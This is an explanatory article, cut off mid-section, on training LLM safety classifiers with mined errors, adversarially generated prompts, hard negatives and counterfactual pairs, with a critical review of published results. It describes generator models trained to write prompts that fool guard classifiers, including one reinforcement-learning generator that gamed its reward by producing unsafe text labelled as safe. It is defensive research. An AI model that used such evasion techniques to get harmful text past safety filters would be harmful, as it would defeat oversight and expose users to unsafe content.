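# Training safety classifiers on mistakes and hard examples: the case for it and the evidence against it

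## Safety classifiers, their mistakes, and the idea of training on them

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels text as harmful or harmless. Companies that build products on large language models (LLMs) use these classifiers to screen what users type, what the model writes back, or both. A classifier that is itself a language model is usually called a guard model. Safety classifiers let some harmful text through and block some harmless text. A developer who wants fewer errors can pay for a bigger model or design a new architecture. A cheaper option is to keep the model and change its training data. Error mining does this by finding examples the model gets wrong and training it on them or on new variations of them. Researchers disagree about whether mined errors reduce errors more than the same amount of ordinary data, and about what else changes in the classifier when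 it trains on them.

### From a score to a block

A classifier reads either a prompt alone or a prompt together with the model's answer. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with NVIDIA, describes the job as a single decision about whether content is safe and, if it isn't, which policy it breaks. Checking the input can stop an attack before the main model processes it. Checking the output catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests.

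A safety classifier normally bases its label on a numerical score. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) treats the classifier as a function that gives each text a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text that looks more harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every text that scores above it. The application can then refuse the prompt, cut off the answer or send the text to a human reviewer.

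Real systems are a little more complicated. The small classifiers in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) return seven scores, one for each category of harm, and a prompt counts as blocked if any score passes 0.5. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard that works while the main model is still writing. It produces a new score after every token (a word or a fragment of one) and stops the answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. The higher threshold is for answers that comply at once and briefly, where the guard may have only a token or two to go on. The lower threshold catches answers that drift into harm gradually.

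A safety classifier's false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Recall is the share of harmful texts that it flags, and the false-negative rate is the share that it misses, or one minus recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. According to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, a high false-positive rate spoils the product for people whose content is safe, while a high false-negative rate exposes users to unsafe content.

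Lowering the threshold flags more harmful and harmless text, so recall and the false-positive rate rise together, and a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate. Na therefore compares recall at a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, reasoning that operators cannot tolerate blocking much ordinary traffic. At that rate, a classifier with 395 million parameters caught 44.8% of harmful texts, while a guard model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict caught 10.1%. The two had roughly the same F1 at their normal settings.

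### Why most mistakes are false alarms

Suppose a product receives 100,000 prompts a day, of which 1% are harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 4%. Of the 1,000 harmful prompts, the classifier catches 900 and misses 100. Of the 99,000 harmless ones, it flags 3,960. Only 900 of the 4,860 flags are correct, so precision is about 18.5%. The classifier makes 4,060 mistakes in total, and about 97.5% of them are false alarms.

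A developer who collects the day's errors and trains on them as they stand is training almost entirely on harmless texts labeled "harmless". The easiest way for the classifier to fit these examples is to flag less, which usually makes it miss more harmful texts as well.

How lopsided the pool is depends on where the errors come from. Here is the same classifier, with the same recall and false-positive rate, on 100,000 texts with different shares of harm:

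| Harmful share | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | False alarms as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 100 | 3,960 | 18.5% | 97.5% |
| 7% | 6,300 | 700 | 3,720 | 62.9% | 84.2% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 95.7% | 28.6% |

About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, a test set of real prompts from a public chatbot demo, are toxic. In the HarmBench test that Lenin and colleagues use, half of the answers are unsafe. Training on errors from live traffic would therefore push this classifier towards leniency, while training on errors from a balanced benchmark would push it towards strictness.

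Benchmarks can also overstate precision. About 90% of the prompts in da Cruz Filho and colleagues' test set are harmful, and on it one of their classifiers has 98.6% precision even though it flags 10.3% of harmless prompts. If its recall (77.1%) and false-positive rate stayed the same on traffic that was 1% harmful, its precision would be about 7%.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, September 2026) tested specialised guard models on a sample closer to live traffic. The researchers drew 1,000 random posts from Bluesky and judged 2.7% of them unsafe under the platform's policy. Llama Guard 4, Meta's guard model, flagged 11.5% of the posts using its own list of harms, with an F1 score of 0.14. Its F1 was 0.24 when its instructions included Bluesky's policy, while the general-purpose Llama 4 model it was based on scored 0.44 with the same policy.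 Shieldstral, a guard model designed to follow whatever policy the operator supplies, scored 0.13, compared with 0.35 for its own general-purpose base. It caught 96% of the unsafe posts, but only by flagging about a third of all posts.

These numbers call for some caution because 2.7% of 1,000 posts is only 27 posts, and the study's co-authors, who are not professional moderators, supplied the labels. Guard models are also trained on conversations with chatbots, which differ from social network posts with pictures. Still, the general-purpose models did better on the same posts, so the posts were not impossible to judge. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a fixed list of harms makes a guard such as Llama Guard hard to steer towards another policy. If so, at least part of the problem lies in the training data.

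### Small students and their teachers

If general-purpose models do better, a company might use one as its classifier, but running it on every request would add delay and expense. Artificial Analysis calls classifiers a tax because they add both without adding any feature a user asked for. The limits are tighter on phones. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HarmAug* that handsets at the time had 6 to 12 gigabytes of memory, most of it unavailable to any one app, which ruled out a guard with 7 billion parameters even after compression. They add that small guards are cheaper to retrain when new attacks appear. Small guards can also be good enough. Na's 395-million-parameter classifier matches a reasoning guard about three times its size with roughly a hundredth of the computation, and one of da Cruz Filho and colleagues' classifiers, with 66 million parameters, needs about 24 milliseconds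 per prompt on an ordinary desktop processor.

The standard way to get a good small model is distillation, which means training a student, usually the smaller model, to reproduce the outputs of a stronger teacher. Write p for the teacher's probability that a text is harmful and q for the student's. The cross-entropy loss on that text is

−[p · log q + (1 − p) · log(1 − q)]

and training adjusts the student to make the average of this quantity small. For any given p, the loss is lowest when q equals p.

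The teacher's label can be soft or hard. A soft label is the teacher's probability, say 0.7, while a hard label is only its verdict, so 0.7 becomes 1. Training on the hard label pushes the student to be more certain than its teacher, because a student score of 0.95 gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.05 and a score of 0.70 gives 0.36. With the soft label, the same scores give losses of 0.93 and 0.61, and the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher's probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) uses the field's term for the extra information in soft labels, "dark knowledge".

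Often the training texts already have labels of their own, from human annotators for instance, and developers then mix the two sources. Lee and colleagues minimise

(1 − λ) · KL(teacher ‖ student) + λ · cross-entropy(dataset label, student)

where λ lies between 0 and 1. The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it differs from the soft-label cross-entropy only by an amount that the student cannot affect. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) gives the same kind of mixture for losses in general and then analyses the pure case, in which the dataset's own label has no weight. In that case nothing in the loss pulls the student away from the teacher when the teacher is wrong.

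Safety work uses hard labels heavily. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used an existing guard, Llama Guard 3 8B, to label about 97,000 prompts for their student models. For *ExpGuard*, a guard for finance, medicine and law, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three LLMs from different developers to label each example and kept it only if at least two chose the same category of harm.

A data-centric method keeps the model and the loss fixed and changes only which texts go into the training set. This is appealing partly because it makes the effect easy to attribute. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues, for example, trained the same small network on 75,022 prompts and then on 97,354, adding datasets whose licences forbid commercial use. The main accuracy score barely moved (from 0.422 to 0.427, out of a maximum of 1), while the false-positive rate rose from 16.7% to 19.3%. Each version was trained only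 once, so the size of the change may be mostly noise, but it still suggests that more data need not mean a better classifier. Na found something similar: training on a quarter of the corpus already gave an F1 of 81.43, against 82.90 for all of it. Perhaps the extra examples were too easy to teach the model much, and harder ones would do more. It is also possible that the benchmarks have little room left for improvement, whatever the data.

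### Where difficult examples come from

A hard example is one that a given model gets wrong or is unsure about, so a text can be hard for one classifier and easy for another. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues tested their classifiers on 600 harmless prompts, many of which superficially resemble violations. A simple classifier based on word and character frequencies wrongly flagged about 151 of them. A student with half a billion parameters wrongly flagged 23, so it got at least about 128 of the simple classifier's false alarms right.

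The most direct source of hard examples is the model's own mistakes. Lenin and colleagues trained a first version of their guard, collected its errors, discarded those they attributed to a wrong test label or a difference over policy, and sorted the rest into types of failure. They then generated 106,043 new answers based on those types. A developer can instead collect the mistakes of a weaker model, which may be cheaper to run or have existed for longer. However, the stronger model may already handle most of the texts that the weaker one got wrong.

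Other difficult data can be collected without running a model. A hard negative is a harmless text that shares its topic or wording with harmful ones, such as a sentence in which "coke" means a drink or "kill the lights" means turn them off. XSTest, a widely used test set, contains 250 harmless prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe ones. It is designed to expose over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Harmful requests can also look harmless. Choi and colleagues give the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so this is a request for help with misrepresentation, but a classifier that hasn't learned the term is unlikely to flag it.

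Developers write hard negatives because they suspect that a classifier relies on a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the label in training but does not determine it. A counterfactual pair targets the shortcut more directly. Its two texts differ by a small edit that changes the correct label, so the classifier cannot tell them apart by anything they share. HaloGuard 1.0, the earlier prompt guard on which HaloGuard 2.0 builds, already paired harmful prompts with harmless counterparts. For answers, Lenin and colleagues relax the small-edit requirement and pair a safe and a harmful answer to the same prompt, with similar vocabulary and length. The first version of their classifier told the two apart in only 13.9% of pairs, because it was scoring the prompt and largely ignoring the answer. That strategy worked well on the training data, where about 98% of the harmful answers were harmful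 from the first token.

There are three positions on how useful this difficult data is. Supporters of error mining hold that mistakes are the most useful data a developer can get, because a classifier learns little from texts it already handles correctly. Sceptics reply that ordinary data works as well for the same number of examples or the same budget, and that studies without this comparison credit the errors with gains that any additional data would have produced. A result from image recognition partly supports both views. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) tested a model that received example pictures of birds in its prompt, with no further training. On species where the model had misclassified every available picture, those pictures beat the correctly classified ones by 68 points, because the correctly classified ones all showed other species. Where both kinds of picture covered the right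 species, the correctly classified ones were 9 points better. The third position is that error-based data mostly replaces some mistakes with others. Lenin and colleagues saw this when they relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching harmful ones. The false-positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points as the classifier began to treat whole topics as safe.

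## The case for training on a model's own mistakes

Supporters argue that a classifier learns little from texts it already handles correctly, because a training text changes the classifier in proportion to the gap between the classifier's score and the correct label. Labels and newly written examples cost money, so supporters conclude that developers should spend it on the kinds of text the classifier gets wrong.

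### What one error contributes

A neural classifier first computes a number z for each text, which can take any value, and then converts z into the score q between 0 and 1. Write y for the correct label: 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to q is (q − y) / [q(1 − q)], and the slope of q with respect to z is q(1 − q). Multiplying them gives the gradient of the loss with respect to z:

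q − y

Training moves z against the gradient, by a step proportional to its size.

If the classifier scores two harmful prompts at 0.99 and 0.05, the gradients are −0.01 and −0.95, so the prompt it missed pushes z up 95 times as hard. A harmless prompt scored at 0.95 has a gradient of +0.95 and pushes z down. With soft labels, the teacher's probability replaces y. If the student scores a text at 0.95 and the teacher scores it at 0.70, the gradient is 0.25, even though both would flag the text.

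This calculation is for single texts, but the small gradients from many easy texts add up. Suppose a classifier gets 9,900 of 10,000 texts right, with a gradient of size 0.01 on each, and 100 wrong, with a gradient of size 0.95 on each. The gradient sizes then total 99 for the texts it gets right and 95 for the texts it gets wrong. The easy texts keep the classifier from getting worse at what it already does well, and training on the errors alone would remove that protection. The formula also gives a mislabeled easy text the same large gradient as a correctly labeled hard one.

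The argument is stronger as a point about cost. If a classifier handles 95% of ordinary texts correctly, a developer who pays for 1,000 more gets only about 50 that the classifier would have got wrong. Collecting 1,000 errors would take about 20,000 texts. In *LLM2LLM*, Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about augmentation, which means writing new training examples based on existing ones. They argue that augmenting every example mostly multiplies the easy cases, which can lengthen training without a noticeable gain.

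### The basic loop

LLM2LLM appeared in March 2024 and its models are now several generations old, but most later versions of error mining follow the same steps:

1. Train the student on the seed data, the labelled examples that the developer starts with.
2. Run the student on a pool of texts with known labels. In LLM2LLM the pool is the training data itself.
3. Collect the texts that the student gets wrong.
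4. Pass them to a teacher, which either supplies better labels or writes new examples around them. In LLM2LLM the teacher writes new examples that test the same idea with different content.
5. Mix the new examples with the existing data.
6. Retrain the student and repeat.

The second step requires labeled data, because a developer finds errors by comparing the classifier's outputs with correct labels. Live traffic arrives without labels, so a person or a teacher model has to label it first, and the teacher model's mistakes then enter the data. In a simpler variant of the fourth step, the developer gives the errors extra weight instead of writing new examples, as Just Train Twice does. In a more laborious variant, the developer asks people to write texts that fool the classifier, over repeated rounds.

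The teacher in LLM2LLM doesn't have to be good at the task, because it sees the correct answer along with each question. It only has to write a similar question with a matching answer. It sometimes gets this wrong, so Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues let it build only on original seed examples that the student model got wrong, never on examples the teacher wrote itself. Otherwise the teacher could turn one faulty example into several more.

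The rule also keeps the dataset small. Suppose there are n seed examples, the student gets a share e of the data wrong in every round, and the teacher writes one new example per error. If the teacher can build on any example in the dataset, the dataset contains n(1 + e)^j examples after j rounds. If it can build only on the seeds, the dataset contains n(1 + j·e). With 100 seeds, an error share of 30% and ten rounds, the dataset grows to 1,379 examples in the first case and 400 in the second.

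Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues tested the loop on five language tasks, with Llama-2-7B as the student and GPT-3.5 as the teacher. The baseline was the same student fine-tuned on the seeds alone. With 74 seeds from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the loop added 391 examples and raised accuracy from 1.0% to 19.6%. The gains shrank as the seed data grew. With all 7,473 GSM8K seeds, it raised accuracy from 36.0% to 41.2%. On CaseHOLD, a legal reading task, the gain was about 33 points with 225 seeds and 0.2 points with 45,000.

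Those comparisons give the error-based version more data than the baseline. The study used several seed sizes, so error-based examples can also be roughly compared with ordinary ones. On SNIPS, which sorts commands to a voice assistant, 70 seeds and 38 error-based examples gave 92.1%, while 105 ordinary examples gave 69.7%. On TREC, which sorts questions by type, 60 seeds and 105 error-based examples gave 78.8%, while 90 ordinary examples gave 80.8%. Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues also ran ablations (tests that remove or replace one part of a method) and report that targeting the errors and repeating the loop are both critical. But their results are most favourable when labelled data is very scarce. Safety classifiers often start with hundreds of thousands of labelled texts, which is closer to the high-data end of the CaseHOLD experiment, where the loop added almost nothing.

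### Training a generator to produce errors

A good classifier soon makes few errors on a fixed pool of examples, which leaves few mistakes to train on. One solution is to train a second model, the generator, to write texts that the current classifier mislabels. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, first circulated in 2025 as DuoGuard. The generator is a language model with 8 billion parameters and few built-in safeguards against writing harmful text. It takes a labelled seed prompt and writes a new prompt in English, French, German or Spanish that should have the same label. The classifier, which has half a billion parameters, then labels the new prompt.

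The two models have opposite objectives. Write c(y | x) for the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y of a generated text x. The classifier's training minimises, and the generator's training maximises, the average of

−log c(y | x) − β · KL(generator ‖ original generator)

The first part is the classifier's loss. The second part penalises the generator for differing from its original version, with a strength set by β. This penalty doesn't depend on the classifier, and without it the generator could score well by writing nonsense.

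Deng and colleagues train the generator through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of outputs of which one is preferable. For each output, DPO compares the probability under the model in training with the probability under a frozen reference copy. Let A be β times the logarithm of that ratio for the preferred output, and B the same quantity for the other output. The loss is

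−log σ(A − B)

where σ is the function that turns z into q in a classifier. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred output more likely, relative to the reference copy, than the other one.

In each round the generator writes eight candidates per seed, and the original generator rates how harmful each candidate is on a scale from 1 to 5. A candidate is preferred if the classifier mislabels it and the rating agrees with the seed's label, meaning 2 or less for a harmless seed and 3 or more for a harmful one. Each preferred candidate is normally paired with one that has the right rating but doesn't fool the classifier. Deng and colleagues add a candidate to the training data only if the classifier mislabels it and it passes the rating check and further checks on length and refusals. They then train a new classifier from scratch on everything collected so far.

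They also prove that the game has an equilibrium, a point at which neither model can do better by changing alone, and that training converges to it. The proof assumes that both models can adopt any probability distribution and that every generated text keeps its label. It also requires a strong pull towards the original generator. Its condition can hold only when β is above 4, but the experiments use 0.01, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will converge there, though it might well do so. Even at equilibrium, the classifier would be at its best against this generator, and real users may write quite differently.

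The rating check deals with the main weakness of the design. A generator can raise the classifier's loss by writing a difficult harmless prompt, but it is often easier to write a harmful prompt that is still labeled "harmless". Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem at Apple in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*. They trained a generator by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward was the classifier's loss, rescaled within each batch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. When they read the output, they found that the generator was writing unsafe text when asked for safe text and the reverse, so the classifier's apparent errors on those texts were correct answers.

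Ilin and colleagues chose hard examples more cautiously in an earlier stage of the same project. They first trained a small classifier and computed its loss on every training example. They discarded the 20% with the highest loss as probable outliers, and from the rest kept the examples with above-average loss, which they call "hard but learnable". They fine-tuned the generator on these examples, had it write 10,000 new ones, and trained the classifier further on the result. The 20% cutoff is a rule of thumb, and it fits poorly with the simple version of the gradient argument, in which the examples with the highest loss teach the most.

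Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHILLGuard*, adapt the two-model design to Chinese, where writers often disguise harmful meaning with homophones, allusions and euphemisms. Their training runs in three iterations:

- In iteration 0, they train a classifier on the seed data, 405,007 prompts.
- In iteration 1, an untuned generator writes four rewrites of each seed prompt. All of them join the seed data, whether or not the classifier gets them wrong, and a new classifier trains on the mixture.
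- In iteration 2, the classifier from iteration 1 labels those rewrites. Its errors supply the preference pairs for tuning the generator, which writes a fresh set of rewrites. The final classifier trains on the seeds and the fresh set.

To build the pairs, Yu and colleagues sort the rewrites into four difficulty levels. Level 1 rewrites fool the classifier and get a quality score of at least 3 out of 5 from the generator, while level 2 rewrites fool it but score lower. Rewrites that don't fool the classifier are level 3 if their score is low and level 4 if it is high. The researchers prefer level 1 to levels 3 and 4, and level 2 to level 4. They leave out pairs of levels 2 and 3, which they consider too noisy. The score measures the rewrite's quality, whereas Deng and colleagues' rating compares its harmfulness with the seed's label, so the Chinese version is less protected against rewrites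 whose correct label has changed.

Yu and colleagues also alter DPO. Standard DPO uses one value of β throughout. Their version, which they call model-aware DPO, multiplies β by

σ(average gap in this batch) / σ(average gap so far)

where the gap is A − B, the model's current margin in favour of the preferred rewrite. If the pairs in a batch are unusually hard for the generator, the gap is small and β falls, which lets the generator move further from its reference copy. A batch gap of 0.5 against a running average of 1, for instance, lowers β from 0.1 to about 0.085.

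### Guards that write out their reasoning

If a guard model reasons before giving its verdict, developers can also use its errors by sampling several attempts at the same text and comparing them. For *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) collected about 127,000 labelled examples from four existing safety datasets. They gave GPT-4o each example with its correct labels and had it write out the reasoning, about 460,000 steps in total. They fine-tuned a guard model on these explanations, then put it through a second stage they call hard-sample DPO.

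For each training example, Liu and colleagues sample k outputs from the fine-tuned guard with considerable randomness, and keep the example only if some verdicts are right and others wrong. One correct output, with its reasoning, becomes the preferred half of a DPO pair, and one incorrect output becomes the other half. They drop examples the guard always gets right, because there is no error to correct, and examples it always gets wrong, because there is no correct output to prefer. The method therefore trains on texts near the guard's decision boundary and excludes its most consistent failures. To find more usable examples, Liu and colleagues also mine the errors of guards trained on different subsets of the data.

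Each example has a weight in the loss, −α · log σ(A − B), where

α = 1 + Norm(number wrong − number right, γ)

and Norm rescales the difference to lie between −γ and γ, with γ below 1. Suppose that k is 4, γ is 0.2 and the rescaling is linear. An example with three wrong outputs and one right one then has a weight of 1.2, an even split has a weight of 1, and an example with one wrong output has a weight of 0.8. With numbers like these, the choice of which examples to keep matters much more than the weighting.

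On-policy distillation is a close relative. In ordinary distillation, a student that writes text learns from outputs that the teacher wrote. Those outputs seldom contain the student's typical missteps, so the student gets little practice at continuing after one. On-policy distillation has the student write the output and the teacher correct it token by token. For a text x and an output o sampled from the student, the loss is the sum over every position t of

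KL(student(next token | x, o up to t) ‖ teacher(next token | x, o up to t))

and training minimises its average over texts and sampled outputs. Imagine that a guard has written its reasoning about a harmful prompt and has reached the verdict. The student gives "harmless" a probability of 0.6 and "harmful" 0.4, while the teacher, reading the same reasoning, gives 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence at that position is about 0.75, and it would be zero if they agreed. The direction of the KL divergence makes it especially costly for the student to favour a token that the teacher considers very unlikely.

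Hard-sample DPO also learns from the student's own outputs, but its feedback on each one depends only on whether the final verdict is right. On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token and needs no label, but it requires a teacher whose probabilities the developer can read and trust. The distinction disappears for a classifier that returns only a score, because it writes nothing that it must later build on, and soft labels already give it the teacher's probability for every text, whether its own score was right or wrong. On-policy distillation can also train a chat model to refuse harmful requests, but such an experiment measures how the chat model responds, so it is at best indirect evidence about a model that labels texts.

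### How much of the gain comes from the errors

All four safety projects report strong results against existing guards, but those guards differ from the new ones in size, training data and much else. CHILLGuard comes closest to the comparison that sceptics ask for, between error-based examples and a similar number of other new ones. Iterations 1 and 2 both add rewrites of the same seed prompts, apparently in the same quantity, to the same seed data. The main difference is whether the classifier's errors have shaped the generator. The F1 scores on Yu and colleagues' own test set are:

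| Classifier size | Seed data only | Rewrites, untuned generator | Rewrites, generator tuned on errors (standard DPO) | Rewrites, generator tuned on errors (model-aware DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 63.80 | 77.43 | 72.57 | 82.72 |
| 4 billion | 79.89 | 85.46 | 88.45 | 89.43 |
| 8 billion | 78.87 | 84.42 | 88.85 | 89.77 |

With model-aware DPO, the error-driven step adds 5.29, 3.97 and 5.35 points on top of the gains from ordinary rewrites. This is probably the best evidence for error mining from any of these projects, since the gain appears at all three sizes and extra data alone doesn't explain it. But the ordinary rewrites added 13.63, 5.57 and 5.55 points, so the error-driven step accounts for less than half of the total improvement at each size.

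There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. With standard DPO, the error-driven step lowers the smallest classifier's score by 4.86 points. The two forms of DPO differ only in β, and as long as the gaps are positive, the adjustment can't change β by more than a factor of two. It is surprising that such a small change to the generator's training makes a difference of about 10 points. Either the method is fragile or the scores vary a lot between runs, and Yu and colleagues give only one score for each version. The test set also resembles the training data. Nearly 32,000 of its 51,745 prompts are rewrites by a language model, and only 1,184 are original prompts from real users. A classifier trained on many rewrites may have become good at rewrites in particular. On the study's eight other Chinese tests, the final 8-billion-parameter guard averages an F1 of about 76, against 68 for Llama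 Guard 3, but Yu and colleagues compare the iterations only on their own test.

DuoGuard's evidence is harder to interpret. In English, its half-billion-parameter classifier has an average F1 of 74.9 over six benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. It is about 16 points ahead on both ToxicChat and BeaverTails, whose training portions are part of its seed data. It is 6 points behind on XSTest, the set of harmless lookalikes and unsafe prompts, and 8 points behind on OpenAI's moderation test set.

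Deng and colleagues test their loop only by comparing successive iterations. F1 in French, German and Spanish rises substantially after the first round, and by the second these languages have nearly caught up with English. But English makes up 81% of the roughly two million seed examples and only 13% of the new ones, so the loop adds a great deal of text in the languages that improve. In another of their experiments, adding ordinary French seed data to an English-only training set raised F1 on a French test from 51.3 to 65.2 without any error mining. They don't compare the loop's data with generated text that the classifier had labelled correctly, in the same amount and languages, so the improvement could come mostly from having more text in those languages.

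The Apple experiments point the other way, at least for reinforcement learning. Ilin and colleagues report F1 and AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. AUPR summarises performance over all thresholds, and a perfect classifier has an AUPR of 1. Their classifier has 300 million parameters, and its results on ToxicChat are:

| Training of the classifier | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned existing data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
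| With examples from a generator fine-tuned on hard examples | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| With examples from a generator trained by reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning repeated | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Fine-tuning the generator on hard examples improves the classifier's AUPR on ToxicChat but lowers its F1. The new classifier seems to rank texts better, but its default threshold suits ToxicChat less well. On HarmBench, F1 rises from 0.839 to 0.874. Because every HarmBench prompt in this experiment is harmful, this means recall rises from about 72% to 78%. If the new classifier flags more prompts, that would explain both the higher F1 on HarmBench and the lower F1 on ToxicChat, where most prompts are harmless. Reinforcement learning adds nothing to the fine-tuned generator, and a second round makes the classifier clearly worse.

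Ilin and colleagues' table doesn't include a comparison with 10,000 examples from a generator trained on randomly chosen data, so it can't separate the effect of hard examples from that of additional ones. Another experiment in the same study suggests that selecting for difficulty may be the wrong approach. They filtered a million generated examples for those most similar to real ToxicChat prompts, which favours typical examples over difficult ones. F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.77 and AUPR from 0.56 to 0.79. That F1 is higher than any in the table, but the comparison isn't direct because the training mixtures differ and the filter used real validation examples from ToxicChat.

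GuardReasoner's main results combine the effects of several changes. The 8-billion-parameter version has an average F1 of 81.09 on six tests of harmful prompts, against 78.00 for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning and 68.47 for Llama Guard 3. Across all its tasks, it leads those two models by 5.74 and 20.84 points. Llama Guard 3 writes no reasoning and trained on different data, so GuardReasoner's lead over it reflects much more than hard-sample DPO. Reasoning alone may account for a good part of that lead. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), a set of controlled experiments, finds that reasoning guards can compete with other guards after training on a fraction of the data. Liu and colleagues also find that errors pooled from several guards work better than errors from one. This can help a developer choose which errors to train on, but it doesn't show whether errors work better than ordinary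 examples.

The original argument was that error-based examples give more improvement for the money, but CHILLGuard's favourable comparison holds the number of examples roughly constant, not the expense. Tuning a generator and having it write fresh text takes a lot of computation. On hardware comparable to Nvidia's H100 chips, one round of DuoGuard takes about 10 hours to train the classifier, 48 hours to generate text and 16 hours to train the generator, so the classifier's own training is less than a seventh of the total. A developer without a generator to tune could use those 16 hours to produce additional ordinary text, and none of the four projects reports how much that would have improved the classifier.

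## The case for harmless lookalikes and label-flipping pairs

Developers can predict one kind of classifier error before training. Some words appear far more often in harmful texts than in harmless ones, and a classifier trained on those texts tends to treat the words themselves as harmful. Supporters of hard negatives and counterfactual pairs argue that developers should remove this correlation from the data instead of waiting for the false alarms it causes.

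### When one word decides the label

Suppose the word "malware" appears in 100 training prompts, 90 of them harmful and 10 harmless. A classifier that used only this word would minimise its loss by scoring every such prompt at 0.9, so it would flag a student's question about what malware is. If the developer adds 80 harmless prompts containing the word, 90 out of 180 are harmful. The score based on the word alone falls to 0.5, and the classifier has to use other features to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

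The right number of harmless prompts to add depends on the share of all training prompts that are harmful, because a word is uninformative only when the prompts containing it are harmful at that same rate. If 35% of all training prompts are harmful, "malware" still indicates harm when 50% of the prompts containing it are harmful, and the developer needs about 157 extra harmless prompts to bring that figure down to 35%. With 800 extra prompts, however, only 10% of those containing "malware" would be harmful, and the classifier might start to treat the word as a sign of safety.

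*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a guard that Ant Group built for AI agents (models that use tools and carry out tasks), includes a rule against such excess. The developers have 74 open-source language models write risky texts, each paired with a harmless text that shares its surface features. For each type of risk, they use no more of these lookalikes than risky texts. For P risky texts and H lookalikes, they then add up to (3P − H)/2 texts that show other types of risk and up to the same number of ordinary harmless texts. For prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions to take over the agent, this gives 106,265 risky texts, 88,400 lookalikes, 99,724 texts with other risks and 115,197 ordinary ones.

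For malicious code, the developers have 147,935 risky texts but only 46,562 lookalikes. Many intended lookalikes may have failed the quality checks, in which other models relabel each text and the developers discard it if the labels disagree. A harmless text that closely resembles a harmful one is hard to write and label, so such checks may remove some of the most useful examples.

Balancing a single word also leaves other shortcuts open. If all 80 added "malware" prompts are textbook questions, the classifier can learn that textbook phrasing is harmless and keep flagging the word everywhere else. A counterfactual pair leaves less room for this because its two texts have most of their features in common. For example:

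- Harmful: "How can I read my ex-girlfriend's messages without her knowing?"
- Harmless: "How can I tell if my ex-boyfriend is reading my messages without my knowing?"

Both prompts are about secretly reading an ex-partner's messages, but the first asks for help doing it and the second asks for help detecting it.

The gradient q − y shows what the classifier learns from such a pair. A simple classifier might give each word a weight and add the weights up to get z. Each text then contributes q − y to the gradient for the weight of every word it contains. If the classifier scores both prompts at 0.9, "messages" gets −0.1 from the harmful prompt and +0.9 from the harmless one. The total is +0.8, so training lowers the word's weight. When both prompts score q, a shared word has a gradient of 2q − 1, which is zero once both scores reach 0.5. The classifier can then improve only by using the words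 that differ, such as "read", which appears only in the harmful prompt and still has a gradient of −0.5, and "tell", which appears only in the harmless one and has a gradient of +0.5.

However, this simple classifier learns from any difference between the two prompts, including accidental ones. "Ex-girlfriend" also appears only in the harmful prompt, so its weight rises along with that of "read". A developer would need other pairs with the genders reversed to cancel this out. Guard models combine words in much more complicated ways, but they can learn accidental differences too.

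### From identity terms to minimal edits

The idea is older than guard models. In 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Google worked on a toxic-comment classifier that gave high scores to harmless sentences containing identity terms such as "gay". They added non-toxic texts with these terms to the training data. This balanced how often the terms appeared in toxic and non-toxic texts, but it didn't pair each harmless text with a similar toxic one.

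Two years later, Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton had people edit texts just enough to flip the correct label. For example, an editor might make a favourable film review unfavourable but leave the plot summary alone. Classifiers trained on only the original texts or only the edited ones failed on the other set. Those trained on both relied less on shortcuts and did better on texts from other sources, as Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) recount in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*. Later studies disputed whether the pairs beat the same amount of ordinary data, and some found that the edits create their own biases.

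Human editing is slow and expensive, which limited the method to fairly small datasets. Language models can now write the second example in each pair, so developers can apply the method to an entire safety policy.

### A harmless mirror for every harm

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the prompt guard that preceded HaloGuard 2.0, does this on a large scale. Researchers at Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute of Technology and Sciences in India published it in July, in versions with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. Its developers start from a constitution, a written policy that describes what to block and what to allow. They adapted this approach from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, whose weights are not public. The constitution has 2,940 subcategories, and language models write training prompts for each.

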